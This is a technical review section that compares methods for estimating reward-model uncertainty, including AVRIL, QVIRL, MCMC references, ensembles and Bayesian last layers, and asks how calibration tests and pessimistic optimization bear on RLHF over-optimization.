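With one hidden layer, choosing by mean-field variance was far worse than choosing at random, because the method skipped whole clusters near the center of the data. With four layers, it was no better than random. The same selection rule was very effective with exact inference, so the approximation caused the poor results. Pessimism avoids high-variance options rather than seeking them, but it also depends on which options have the largest variance.

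This dataset has 14 input dimensions, and most of its variation lies along one of them, so many points fall between others. That may be less common in the features of a language model, which have thousands of dimensions. Neither side of the debate tested reward models.

The argument from depth doesn't apply to a Bayesian last layer, because the reward is linear in the uncertain weights, as in the example of length and formatting. But a single layer doesn't need the mean-field assumption, because a full covariance matrix for 4,096 features has only about 17 million entries, compared with billions of weights in the language model beneath it.

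## Comparisons with posteriors that can be computed accurately

On a small enough problem, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can sample from a reward posterior accurately enough to serve as a reference for faster methods. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) used such a reference to test AVRIL and the paper's own method, QVIRL, both of which use variational inference to learn rewards from an expert's demonstrations. AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow while QVIRL's were about right, so variational inference does not in itself make the intervals too narrow.

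### The reference sampler

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ValueWalk, the sampler behind the reference. Older samplers have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem to get from each proposed reward to its Q-values. ValueWalk proposes the Q-values first and gets the reward from the Bellman equation, which takes one step:

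R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

ValueWalk then accepts or rejects the proposal according to the prior density of that reward and the likelihood of the expert's actions. In a gridworld with 144 states, it needed 0.77 seconds for each effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk, an older sampler. On a gridworld with nine states, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two samplers' results for any of the nine rewards. This agreement is a good reason to trust ValueWalk as a reference. It is still slow on larger problems, taking between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, while AVRIL took one to five minutes.

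### How QVIRL differs from AVRIL

If we know how actions change the state, the optimal Q-values determine the reward exactly, so all the reward uncertainty in the true posterior comes from uncertainty about the Q-values. AVRIL learns a single Q-function, which leaves out that uncertainty. The σ it still outputs depends on the prior and on λ, the weight of the Bellman term that links its two networks.

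QVIRL learns a distribution over the Q-values instead. For each state and action, an encoder outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, which is a short vector. The closer two embeddings are, the more strongly QVIRL correlates the two Q-values. Any set of Q-values then has a joint normal distribution, and the Bellman equation turns it into a distribution over rewards. If an action always leads to the same next state, whose value is V′, the variance of the reward is

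Var(R) = Var(Q) − 2γ · Cov(Q, V′) + γ² · Var(V′)

Suppose that Q and V′ each have a standard deviation of 10 and that γ = 0.9. The reward then has a standard deviation of 13.5 if Q and V′ are uncorrelated, but only 3.2 if their correlation is 0.95. They are usually strongly correlated, because the Q-values along a path include many of the same future rewards. Demonstrations also do not determine the level of the Q-values, because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the expert's choice probabilities unchanged, as with rewards under Bradley-Terry. A mean-field distribution over the Q-values could not represent either the correlations along a path or the shared uncertainty about the level.

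QVIRL's loss also gives the prior the correct weight in gridworlds. It contains one KL term for the joint distribution of all the rewards, so Bayes' rule fixes the balance between prior and data. The method still approximates the maximum of several normal variables as normal, and it uses a formula to approximate an average over the expert's choice probabilities.

### Coverage in 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8×8 gridworlds. They drew the reward of each of the 64 states from a normal distribution with mean −1 and, judging by the densities they report, standard deviation 3. A noisy expert supplied five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so the data covered at most 25 states. ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from each posterior.

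| Measure | MCMC | QVIRL | AVRIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Wasserstein distance from the MCMC posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Difference in predicted actions from MCMC | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

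The Wasserstein distance is the average distance, in units of reward, that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last row gives the total variation distance between predicted policies, which ranges from 0 to 1. AVRIL is only slightly worse than QVIRL on that measure, so a method can predict actions almost as well as another and still have much worse intervals.

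Standard deviations that are all too small by the same factor would not explain AVRIL's results. If that were the only error, coverage of 52.1% would imply a factor of 0.43, and the average log density for normal posteriors would be about −3.8. The actual average is −7.57, so the errors are much worse in some states than in others, or the means are also wrong. In the plotted posteriors, the means are too close to the prior. Multiplying every standard deviation by one constant could restore the average coverage, but it would not correct the means or the uneven errors across states.

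QVIRL's coverage doesn't show that it learned anything useful, because a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior for every state would also cover 90% of the true rewards, with an average log density of about −2.52. The exact posterior can't do much better, because five short demonstrations contain little information about most of the 64 rewards. AVRIL does far worse than the prior. The evidence that QVIRL learned something useful comes from its smaller distance to the MCMC posterior and from the policies below.

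The test probably doesn't measure the amortization gap. With only 64 states, QVIRL can store a mean for each state and a full covariance matrix directly, without an encoder, and Bajgar and colleagues describe a version that does this. They don't specify whether AVRIL used an encoder. QVIRL uses an encoder in larger problems, but the KL term then covers only a sample of states and its weight has to be tuned, so the balance between the KL term and the likelihood no longer follows from Bayes' rule. Those problems had no MCMC reference.

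### Tuning AVRIL

Bajgar and colleagues developed QVIRL, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they gave AVRIL two advantages. They extended it to use the gridworld's known dynamics, which the original version does not. They also chose the λ that brought AVRIL's posterior closest to the MCMC samples on ten separate gridworlds, which a user without such samples couldn't do.

They selected λ by Wasserstein distance, so a different value might have given better coverage. Better coverage would not necessarily be an improvement, because a small enough λ returns AVRIL to the prior, which has good coverage but is uninformative.

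The range between the two extremes is narrow. In a 3×3 gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues compared three values of λ:

| λ | AVRIL's posterior |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Essentially the prior |
| 0.2 | Standard deviation below 0.2 in five of nine states, where MCMC gives 40 to 64 |
| 0.5 | Standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of nine states |

This fits the threshold in the formula for AVRIL's optimal σ, although the threshold's position depends on how often the code counts each term. Bajgar and colleagues say that Chan and van der Schaar do not explain how to choose λ. Chan and van der Schaar's gridworld check had no reference posterior. They saw a larger σ where visits were rare, but this pattern can appear even when every σ is many times too small.

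The earlier ValueWalk paper also found AVRIL's posterior too narrow in another 3×3 gridworld, where the true rewards of the goal and of an obstacle were both extremely unlikely under it. No independent group has repeated these comparisons yet.

### Risk-averse policies

Pessimistic optimization can use QVIRL's posterior to penalize uncertain rewards. In one small gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues told an agent the reward of every tile except one, which lay on a shortcut to the goal. Under the posterior mean, the shortcut was worth 8.0 and the way around 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from the rewards lowered the shortcut's value to 2.7, and the agent went around.

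In the 100 random gridworlds, two policies were trained from each posterior. The first maximizes the expected return under the posterior mean. The second maximizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions drawn from the method's own posterior. The table gives the return under the true reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100. The last two columns show how the same policies perform under the MCMC posterior.

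| Policy | True return | Expected return, MCMC posterior | Worst 10%, MCMC posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCMC, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| MCMC, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With the MCMC posterior, caution did not measurably change the true return, which agrees with the theory that an exact posterior needs no penalty. With AVRIL, caution raised the return by 59 points, from worse than random to about half of what MCMC achieved.

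AVRIL's means were wrong as well as its σ, so its result shows that caution can limit the damage from a bad reward estimate. It doesn't show that σ was larger where the means were wrong, because even a σ that is the same in every state can improve a policy of this kind. Suppose that each state's reward has an independent standard deviation of 1. With γ = 0.9, staying in one state forever gives a return with a standard deviation of 10, while alternating between two states gives about 7.1. A cautious policy therefore spreads its visits and relies less on any single overestimated reward. When a language model's whole response is one action, the policy can't spread its visits, so an equal penalty would have no such benefit. Repeating the experiment with AVRIL's σ values replaced by their average could show whether the differences in σ mattered, but Bajgar and colleagues don't report such a control.

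QVIRL's results show that correct coverage is not enough either. Under the MCMC posterior, QVIRL's cautious policy lowered expected return by 17 points and improved the worst 10% of cases by less than one point. The MCMC policy lowered expected return by 4 points and improved the worst 10% by 2. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. A 90% interval gives little information about how bad the remaining cases are or which rewards are likely to be low together, and the worst 10% of returns depends on both.

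The last row shows that a strongly risk-averse agent would reject the truly optimal policy even with accurate uncertainty estimates. That policy does poorly under the MCMC posterior, averaging −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases, because it enters states about which the demonstrations contain little information.

### Choosing what to ask

Active learning also depends on which uncertainties are largest. Bajgar and colleagues had each method choose up to 30 starting states, one at a time, and the expert gave a short demonstration from each. Each choice was the state expected to provide the most information about the reward. QVIRL nearly matched MCMC. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about ten queries, which suggests that its uncertainty did not respond enough to new data. We would expect this if the best σ for a state doesn't depend on how many times the state occurs in the data.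 *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, tried AVRIL for the same purpose and found its uncertainty unreliable.

### Why a good return is weak evidence

MAVRL, which extends AVRIL to several kinds of feedback, has also been compared with an MCMC baseline. In three gridworlds, Baur and colleagues found that MAVRL led to policies with similar or better returns and took less than 5 seconds to train, compared with about 155 seconds for MCMC. This is a strong result for anyone who needs only a reward estimate.

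Comparing the returns of MAVRL and MCMC does not test the variance, because the policies trained on the reward estimate without an uncertainty penalty. Multiplying every σ by ten afterwards would have changed none of the returns. MAVRL also sometimes did better than MCMC, and since no approximation can be closer to the posterior than the posterior itself, the return must measure something other than closeness to the posterior. Baur and colleagues could have used the MCMC samples for a coverage test on the same gridworlds, but they don't report one.

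AVRIL's results suggest that a method can achieve high returns even when its uncertainty estimates are poor. In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies on three control tasks, and AVRIL came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations. Yet its predictions of the expert's actions tended to become less certain as it saw more demonstrations, while ValueWalk's became more certain.

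### Coverage of amortized posteriors in the sciences

More extensive coverage tests exist in simulation-based inference, where scientists infer a simulator's parameters θ from an observation x. For example, θ might be the masses of two colliding black holes and x the gravitational wave that a detector records. A simulator can generate many pairs of θ and x for which the true θ is known.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested amortized and non-amortized methods on seven problems, using between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations for training. For each amortized method, they trained five networks at each size and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new pairs. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with small training sets, but large ones did not guarantee good coverage.

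These conditions are more favorable than those of a reward model. One of the amortized methods, neural posterior estimation, trains a network to give a high density to the true θ for each x. This minimizes KL(p ‖ q), which does not have the ELBO's bias towards narrow distributions. The network also learns from the true θ, whereas a reward encoder is never trained on true rewards. The remaining overconfidence must come from other sources, such as fitting a flexible network to a limited number of simulations.

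Amortization doesn't seem to be the main problem. The amortized methods tended to be more conservative than methods that approximate one posterior at a time. Hermans and colleagues suggest that some of these non-amortized methods reinforce their own mistakes. They alternate between estimating the posterior and running new simulations at parameters with high estimated probability. If an early estimate wrongly excludes some parameters, later rounds may never simulate them.

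Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave higher coverage than a single network did on average, although some of these ensembles were still overconfident. Training each network on a different resample of the data did not reliably help. Hermans and colleagues also propose correcting the regions after training. If a network's 97% regions contain the true value 90% of the time, one can report them as 90% regions. This corrects the average coverage but does not change how the regions rank by width.

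They argue that an interval that is too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow, because a scientist who wrongly excludes the truth may search in the wrong place. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, repeats the argument. The argument applies only partly to pessimism, which also needs narrow intervals on good responses.

An estimator that always returns the prior would pass a coverage test, so Hermans and colleagues recommend also reporting the information gain, which is the posterior's log density at the true value minus the prior's. In the 8×8 gridworlds, the information gain is about 0.08 nats per state for both MCMC and QVIRL, and about −5 for AVRIL.

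### Simulation-based calibration

Most reward models are too large for an MCMC reference. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that doesn't need one:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Run the inference method on the dataset and draw L samples from the posterior it reports.
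4. Count how many samples lie below the true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the inference is exact, the true value and the L samples all come from the same distribution given the dataset. The true value is then equally likely to take any position among them, so the histogram is flat apart from random variation. If the reported posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside the samples too often and the histogram is U-shaped. For example, if a method reports normal posteriors with the right means but half the right standard deviation, the lowest 5% and highest 5% of ranks each contain about 21% of the cases. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a bias tilts the histogram.

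The test needs to be repeated on many simulated datasets. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that recovering one known value proves little, because a correct 95% interval misses the truth in 5% of simulations and Bayesian intervals are calibrated only on average over the prior. Talts and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets from a simple linear regression. A widely used variational method failed the test, greatly underestimating the slope, while an accurate MCMC method passed.

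The test checks the computation, assuming the model is right. For a reward model, the simulated annotators would follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so a flat histogram wouldn't be evidence about people who don't. Like coverage, the test also can't detect a method that always returns the prior.

It would also take more computation for a reward encoder than for the networks that Hermans and colleagues tested. Those networks take the whole observation as input, so each new dataset requires only one pass. A reward encoder takes a single response as input, and its weights reflect one preference dataset, so each simulated dataset would require training the reward model again. ICRM, which reads example comparisons in its prompt, and the user encoder in variational preference learning would need only one pass per dataset.

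Step 1 is also difficult because several of the objectives derived from AVRIL give each reward its own independent prior, so even similar responses would get unrelated true rewards. A useful test needs a prior over whole reward functions, which those objectives do not define.

With such a prior, researchers could use the test to check uncertainty under optimization. Talts and colleagues note that one can rank any one-dimensional quantity of interest. A natural choice is the true reward of the response that best-of-n selects using the trained reward model. An exact posterior would still give a flat histogram, because this selection does not bias it. If a reward model's histogram were flat for randomly chosen responses but tilted for selected ones, its uncertainty would be miscalibrated on the responses where a pessimistic policy relies on it.

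## Calibration on held-out preferences: ensembles, Bayesian heads and variational heads

Researchers usually test a reward model's uncertainty on held-out preferences, labelled comparisons that the model did not train on. Several methods do well on such tests, but the two broadest studies comparing methods, both from 2026, report no results for an amortized variational reward model. A model can also pass these tests while its reward variances are badly wrong.

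### How RewardUQ measures uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares four methods. Two keep the language model frozen and add a small component on top of its internal representation of the response, either an ensemble of 20 small networks or a Bayesian last layer. The other two also train the language model. One uses an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the network's weights. The other applies Monte Carlo dropout, with 20 random masks, to a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). A DPO model has no separate reward output, so its reward for a response depends on how much more probable the response is under the model than under the reference policy.

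The language models come from the Qwen3 family and have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some runs start instead from existing reward models, built on Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Because of the compute they require, the LoRA and dropout methods are tested only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The training sets are UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference mixture (273,000). The test set is RewardBench, a collection of response pairs on chat, safety and reasoning.

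Each method outputs a reward r and an uncertainty u, which give the interval r ± c·u. For two responses A and B, the upper bound on the probability that A wins is

sigmoid((r_A + c·u_A) − (r_B − c·u_B))

and the lower bound reverses the signs of both uncertainties. The predictions themselves have an ordinary expected calibration error. For the bounds, the error counts only the amount by which the observed frequency in a bin falls outside them.

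*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and combines accuracy and confidence in one ranking score:

score = CT / (w + 0.2·(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2·w)

Here w is the accuracy, CT is the share of all comparisons that the model gets right with confidence, and CF is the share that it gets wrong with confidence. The score depends heavily on accuracy, as three invented models show:

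| Model | Accuracy | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero uncertainty everywhere | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Confident in half its correct answers and a tenth of its mistakes | 80% | 40% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Zero uncertainty everywhere | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.62 |

The second model's uncertainty estimates would be very useful to a pessimistic policy, but the model scores barely higher than an equally accurate one without them. A ten-point gain in accuracy would raise the score far more.

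### What RewardUQ found

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks scored higher when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Both frozen-model methods did much better when they started from a model already trained on preferences. When they started from a generic language model, they fell behind the LoRA and dropout methods, which can adapt the representation. Part of the advantage of starting from a preference-trained model is higher accuracy, but these models also made more confident correct predictions.

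Scores improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The evidence for this is indirect. Confident mistakes became rarer with size, but more slowly than confident correct answers became more common. The calibration plots show a different problem in the 0.6-billion-parameter models, whose predictions were mostly close to 50% and slightly overconfident when they were not.

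Calibration errors were generally below 0.10 for the predictions and below 0.04 for the bounds. The clearest exception was the ensemble of small networks on the generic 32-billion-parameter model, where the error for the bounds rose sharply. These figures partly reflect selection, because *RewardUQ* only considered training settings with validation errors below 0.05 for the predictions and 0.01 for the bounds.

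The bound error is also easy to keep low. Bounds that are too wide never increase it, and the formula adds the two uncertainties as if A's reward were always overestimated exactly when B's is underestimated. In the earlier example of two responses with 36 votes between them, the true standard deviation of the reward gap is 0.32, so a range of two standard deviations is ±0.65. A mean-field approximation gives each reward a standard deviation of 0.32, less than half the true value of 0.73. But with c = 2, adding the two uncertainties gives a range of ±1.26 for the gap, so the bounds would look cautious even though both reward variances are far too small.

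With the Bayesian last layer, u can differ substantially from a posterior standard deviation. The full Laplace formula weights each comparison by P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability, and this weight is at most 0.25. *RewardUQ* omits the weight to save computation, so each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. In directions where the data outweigh the prior, u is therefore at most half the Laplace standard deviation. The interval uses c = 0.5, which halves u again. Ranking responses by u may still work well, but k would have to be tuned from scratch for a policy that subtracted k·u.

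*RewardUQ* leaves out policy optimization to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the other factors that affect a training run.

### Keeping the least uncertain half

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests more methods and uses numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Its three datasets contain ratings of responses for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm. Unlike comparisons, ratings make it possible to measure the size of a reward model's error.

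Their own method trains a reward model to output quantiles of the rating, such as the value that the rating falls below 10% of the time. The median serves as the reward. The width of an interval between two quantiles serves as the uncertainty, after an adjustment called conformal prediction:

1. Set aside 20% of the training data.
2. For each response in it, count how many neighboring quantile bands the interval must include to contain the actual rating.
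3. Find the number of bands that is enough for 90% of these responses.
4. Use that number of bands for every new response.

If new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out data, the intervals contain at least 90% of ratings on average. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy optimization may make the intervals less reliable.

More data would not solve a further problem. As the training set grows, the quantiles approach the real spread of ratings for each kind of response, so the interval's width comes to measure aleatoric uncertainty. A response that raters always disagree about keeps a wide interval even after a million ratings. Nothing in the training objective makes the interval wide for a response unlike any in the data.

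To compare methods, Pan and colleagues sort the test responses by reported uncertainty, keep the least uncertain half and measure the mean squared error of the predicted ratings on that half. The table gives this error for some of the methods.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
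| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Evidential regression | 0.557 | 0.403 | 0.098 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, evidential regression, which outputs its uncertainty in one pass like an amortized model, did better than the deep ensemble on two datasets and worse on the third. They also list variational Bayesian last layers among their baselines but report no results for them, so we can't tell from their results whether variational inference or an ensemble gives better uncertainty estimates.

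This test depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Any change that preserves the order, such as multiplying them all by ten, leaves the same responses in the least uncertain half. Suppose three responses have true standard deviations of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5, and a model estimates them as 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41. The model passes because the order is right, but a penalty of k·σ would be almost the same for all three responses. Tuning k can correct a wrong overall scale, but it can't correct the ratios between the uncertainties.

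Even as a test of order, the error on the retained half is hard to interpret, because each method retains different responses. Pan and colleagues also report R², which equals one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the ratings, so we can calculate that variance from the two figures. On UltraFeedback it was about 3.4 for the random half and 1.3 for the deep ensemble's half. The ensemble's error was 68% lower, but the variance was also 62% lower, and R² rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Most of the improvement in error therefore came from keeping responses whose ratings were close together, which are easier for any model to predict.

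Pan and colleagues designed their uncertainty estimate for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They multiply each response's update by signal / (signal + noise), where signal is the estimated variance of true rewards within the group and noise comes from the width of the response's interval. An uncertain response with a high score therefore gets a smaller positive update, whereas a pessimistic penalty could make the update negative.

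The weight does depend on scale. To convert a 90% interval into a standard deviation, Pan and colleagues divide its full width by 1.64. For normally distributed noise, the half-width is 1.64 standard deviations, so their result is twice the correct value and the noise variance is four times the correct value. This error would not show up in their comparison of methods, because it leaves the order unchanged. The abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment, but the experiments cover only the prediction of ratings and include no policy run. The paper lists broader tests of policy training as future work.

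### Does disagreement track error?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had already shown that reward models can be well calibrated without having useful uncertainty estimates. They trained ensembles of reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The models' predicted probabilities were well calibrated, even on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not include. But when Gleave and Irving used the ensemble's disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

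To find out why, they trained an "oracle" model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on part of the data, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. For each test pair, they compared the variance of the ensemble's predictions with the KL divergence between the ensemble's probability and the oracle's. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in how the errors ranked.

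Even perfect uncertainty estimates would not give a correlation of 1, because an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. Suppose that prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the predictions and 2 for the other half, and that the model estimates each prediction's standard deviation exactly. The rank correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the size of the error is then only 0.35. The highest correlation possible for the summaries depends on how much the true uncertainty varied, which nobody measured.

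Two other observations support Gleave and Irving's conclusion that the estimates were poor. The correlation rose with the number of members, so small ensembles were clearly below what was possible, and choosing comparisons by the members' disagreement didn't help. Gleave and Irving suspect the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. They suggest pretraining several models separately, and extrapolate that thousands of members might otherwise be needed.

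The same concern applies to all four methods in *RewardUQ* and to a variance head on a single language model. If the pretrained network represents two responses almost identically, nothing added afterwards will easily distinguish them.

### Variational inference and ensembles in image classification

Neither 2026 comparison reports results for variational inference, so the best evidence on how it compares with ensembles is older and comes from image classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ordinary images and tested them on increasingly distorted ones. The methods included mean-field variational inference over the network's weights and an ensemble of ten networks.

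Good calibration on ordinary images did not carry over to distorted ones. The clearest case was temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by one constant, chosen to make its probabilities match the frequencies on held-out data. It gave good calibration on the ordinary test images, but its calibration error grew significantly as distortion increased. Tuning the penalty coefficient k on ordinary responses has the same weakness.

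The best method depended on the dataset. On MNIST digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images but predicted much better probabilities than the other methods when the digits were heavily rotated or moved. On the harder CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, ensembles had the lowest calibration error under heavy distortion, and five members gave most of the benefit. When Ovadia and colleagues showed the MNIST classifiers images from an unrelated dataset, for which no answer could be right, most methods still gave highly confident predictions.

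In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on hundreds of specialized processors to get the best available approximation to the posterior of modern image classifiers. Deep ensembles resembled this reference more closely than mean-field variational inference did. The finding reversed a common view of the two methods. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* recounts that researchers often presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian competitor that typically beat variational inference in both accuracy and calibration.

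In the same experiments, the accurately sampled posteriors were better than ensembles on ordinary images but surprisingly poor on corrupted ones. Closeness to the posterior therefore can't explain why ensembles are robust to corruption. A reward model's uncertainty might likewise be wrong on unusual responses even without an amortization gap or an approximation gap, because the posterior itself depends on a prior over network weights that nobody chose with such responses in mind.

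These results concern distributions over weights. Neither study tested an encoder that outputs a separate posterior for each input, as AVRIL and its successors do, so they don't establish how such an encoder would compare with an ensemble.

### ICRM on moral dilemmas

Hong and colleagues also tested the calibration of ICRM, an amortized variational model, on a set of human-written moral dilemmas. They reversed the preferences in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. Ideally, the percentage of ICRM's choices that follow the reversed preferences should equal the percentage of examples reversed. The average gap between the two, expressed as fractions, was 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64. A general language model of the same size, prompted to act as a judge, had larger gaps at every number of examples tested.

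Hong and colleagues call this gap an expected calibration error, but unlike the usual one, it uses only ICRM's choices and not its stated probabilities. A model that responded to the 30% by giving the reversed answer a 30% chance on every dilemma would never choose that answer, so its gap would be 0.3. If its stated probabilities matched all eleven fractions in this way, its average gap would be 0.18, more than twice ICRM's. The test shows that ICRM responds gradually to a mixture of preferences, which is useful for steering it, but ICRM's confidence output has no effect on the result.

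### What a preference label leaves out

A preference label records only which of two responses an annotator liked better. Two reward models can therefore make identical predictions about every label in a test set while assigning very different variances to the rewards.

The clearest case is a swap. Take the earlier example in which response A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while B has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the two rewards are independent, the gap between them has a variance of 0.2² + 1.5² = 2.29. Exchanging the two standard deviations leaves this sum unchanged, so every prediction about A against B stays the same. The pessimistic rewards with k = 1 do not:

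| Standard deviations (A, B) | Mean and variance of the gap B − A | Pessimistic rewards (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 1.5 | 1.0, 2.29 | 0.8, 0.5 |
| 1.5, 0.2 | 1.0, 2.29 | −0.5, 1.8 |

Votes on this pair cannot show which response's reward is uncertain, however many are collected. Comparisons with a third response could, but a test set has none if each response appears in only one pair.

Calibration on held-out preferences also doesn't measure uncertainty about a shared constant. Suppose a model adds an unknown constant with a standard deviation of 10 to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. The constant cancels in every comparison. But the standard deviations of A and B become 10.00 and 10.11, so the difference between their penalties falls from 1.3k to 0.11k and pessimism barely affects the choice between them. A penalty on the variance would avoid this because both variances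 rise by exactly 100.

With only one vote per pair, a test can't measure the uncertainty of the gap. Suppose one model predicts a gap of exactly 1, and another predicts a gap with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 2. Both give a 73% chance of winning, so one vote on each of many such pairs can't distinguish them, but two votes per pair could. If the gap is always 1, two independent annotators agree 61% of the time. If it varies as the second model predicts, it is often large in one direction or the other, and the annotators agree 75% of the time. Collecting a second vote on each held-out pair would improve these benchmarks at little expense, provided that annotators share the same tastes. Gleave and Irving's oracle serves a similar purpose, because it supplies the probability itself.

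The test responses also differ from the ones a policy produces, which is a problem separate from the limits above. They come from ordinary models, and nobody selected them for scoring highly under the reward model being tested. Best-of-1,000 typically picks a response from about the top 0.1% of scores. A test set of 3,000 pairs drawn from the same policy would contain about six responses that high, too few to measure coverage. Reinforcement learning can go further, to responses that the starting policy would almost never produce.

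## Uncertainty on the responses that optimization finds

Training moves a policy towards responses unlike those that annotators compared, and reward models are much less accurate on these new responses. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired the responses that a policy generated during RLHF with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. They called a response supported if a next-token model of the reward training data allowed every token in it. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported responses, where guessing would score 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

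*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model's accuracy on the preference data doesn't guarantee its reliability on the responses that optimization finds. Its σ may likewise be reliable on the preference data but not on these responses.

### Why an encoder's variance is exposed

An amortized encoder is trained only on inputs in the dataset, so its σ for an unfamiliar response is an extrapolation. Even the definition of amortized inference in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) requires a good approximation only for inputs drawn from a specified distribution.

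Training a policy on μ − kσ rewards it for finding responses whose reported σ is too small, so errors in σ do more harm than they would without this selection. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar responses all have a true reward of 0, and the encoder's means have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the correct σ is 1 for every response. Suppose the reported σ is correct on average but varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows averages for the response with the highest penalized score.

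| | Accurate σ, k = 2 | Noisy σ, k = 2 | Noisy σ, k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported σ of the winner | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Penalty on the winner | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overestimate in the winner's mean | 3.24 | 2.78 | 2.07 |
| Penalized score of the winner | 1.24 | 1.78 | 1.06 |

A familiar response with a mean of 1.5 and a σ of 0.1 scores 1.3 with k = 2, which beats the typical winner when σ is accurate but loses to it when σ is noisy. In the noisy case, doubling k to 4 puts the familiar response narrowly ahead, with a score of 1.1. But the penalty on the winner stays at about 1.0, because a larger k also selects more strongly for a small σ.

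A Bayesian linear head, such as a Bayesian last layer, has no separate output for σ that could be wrong in this way. Its weights keep their prior variance in any direction of feature space that the training comparisons never tested, so σ is by construction proportional to how far out a response lies in that direction.

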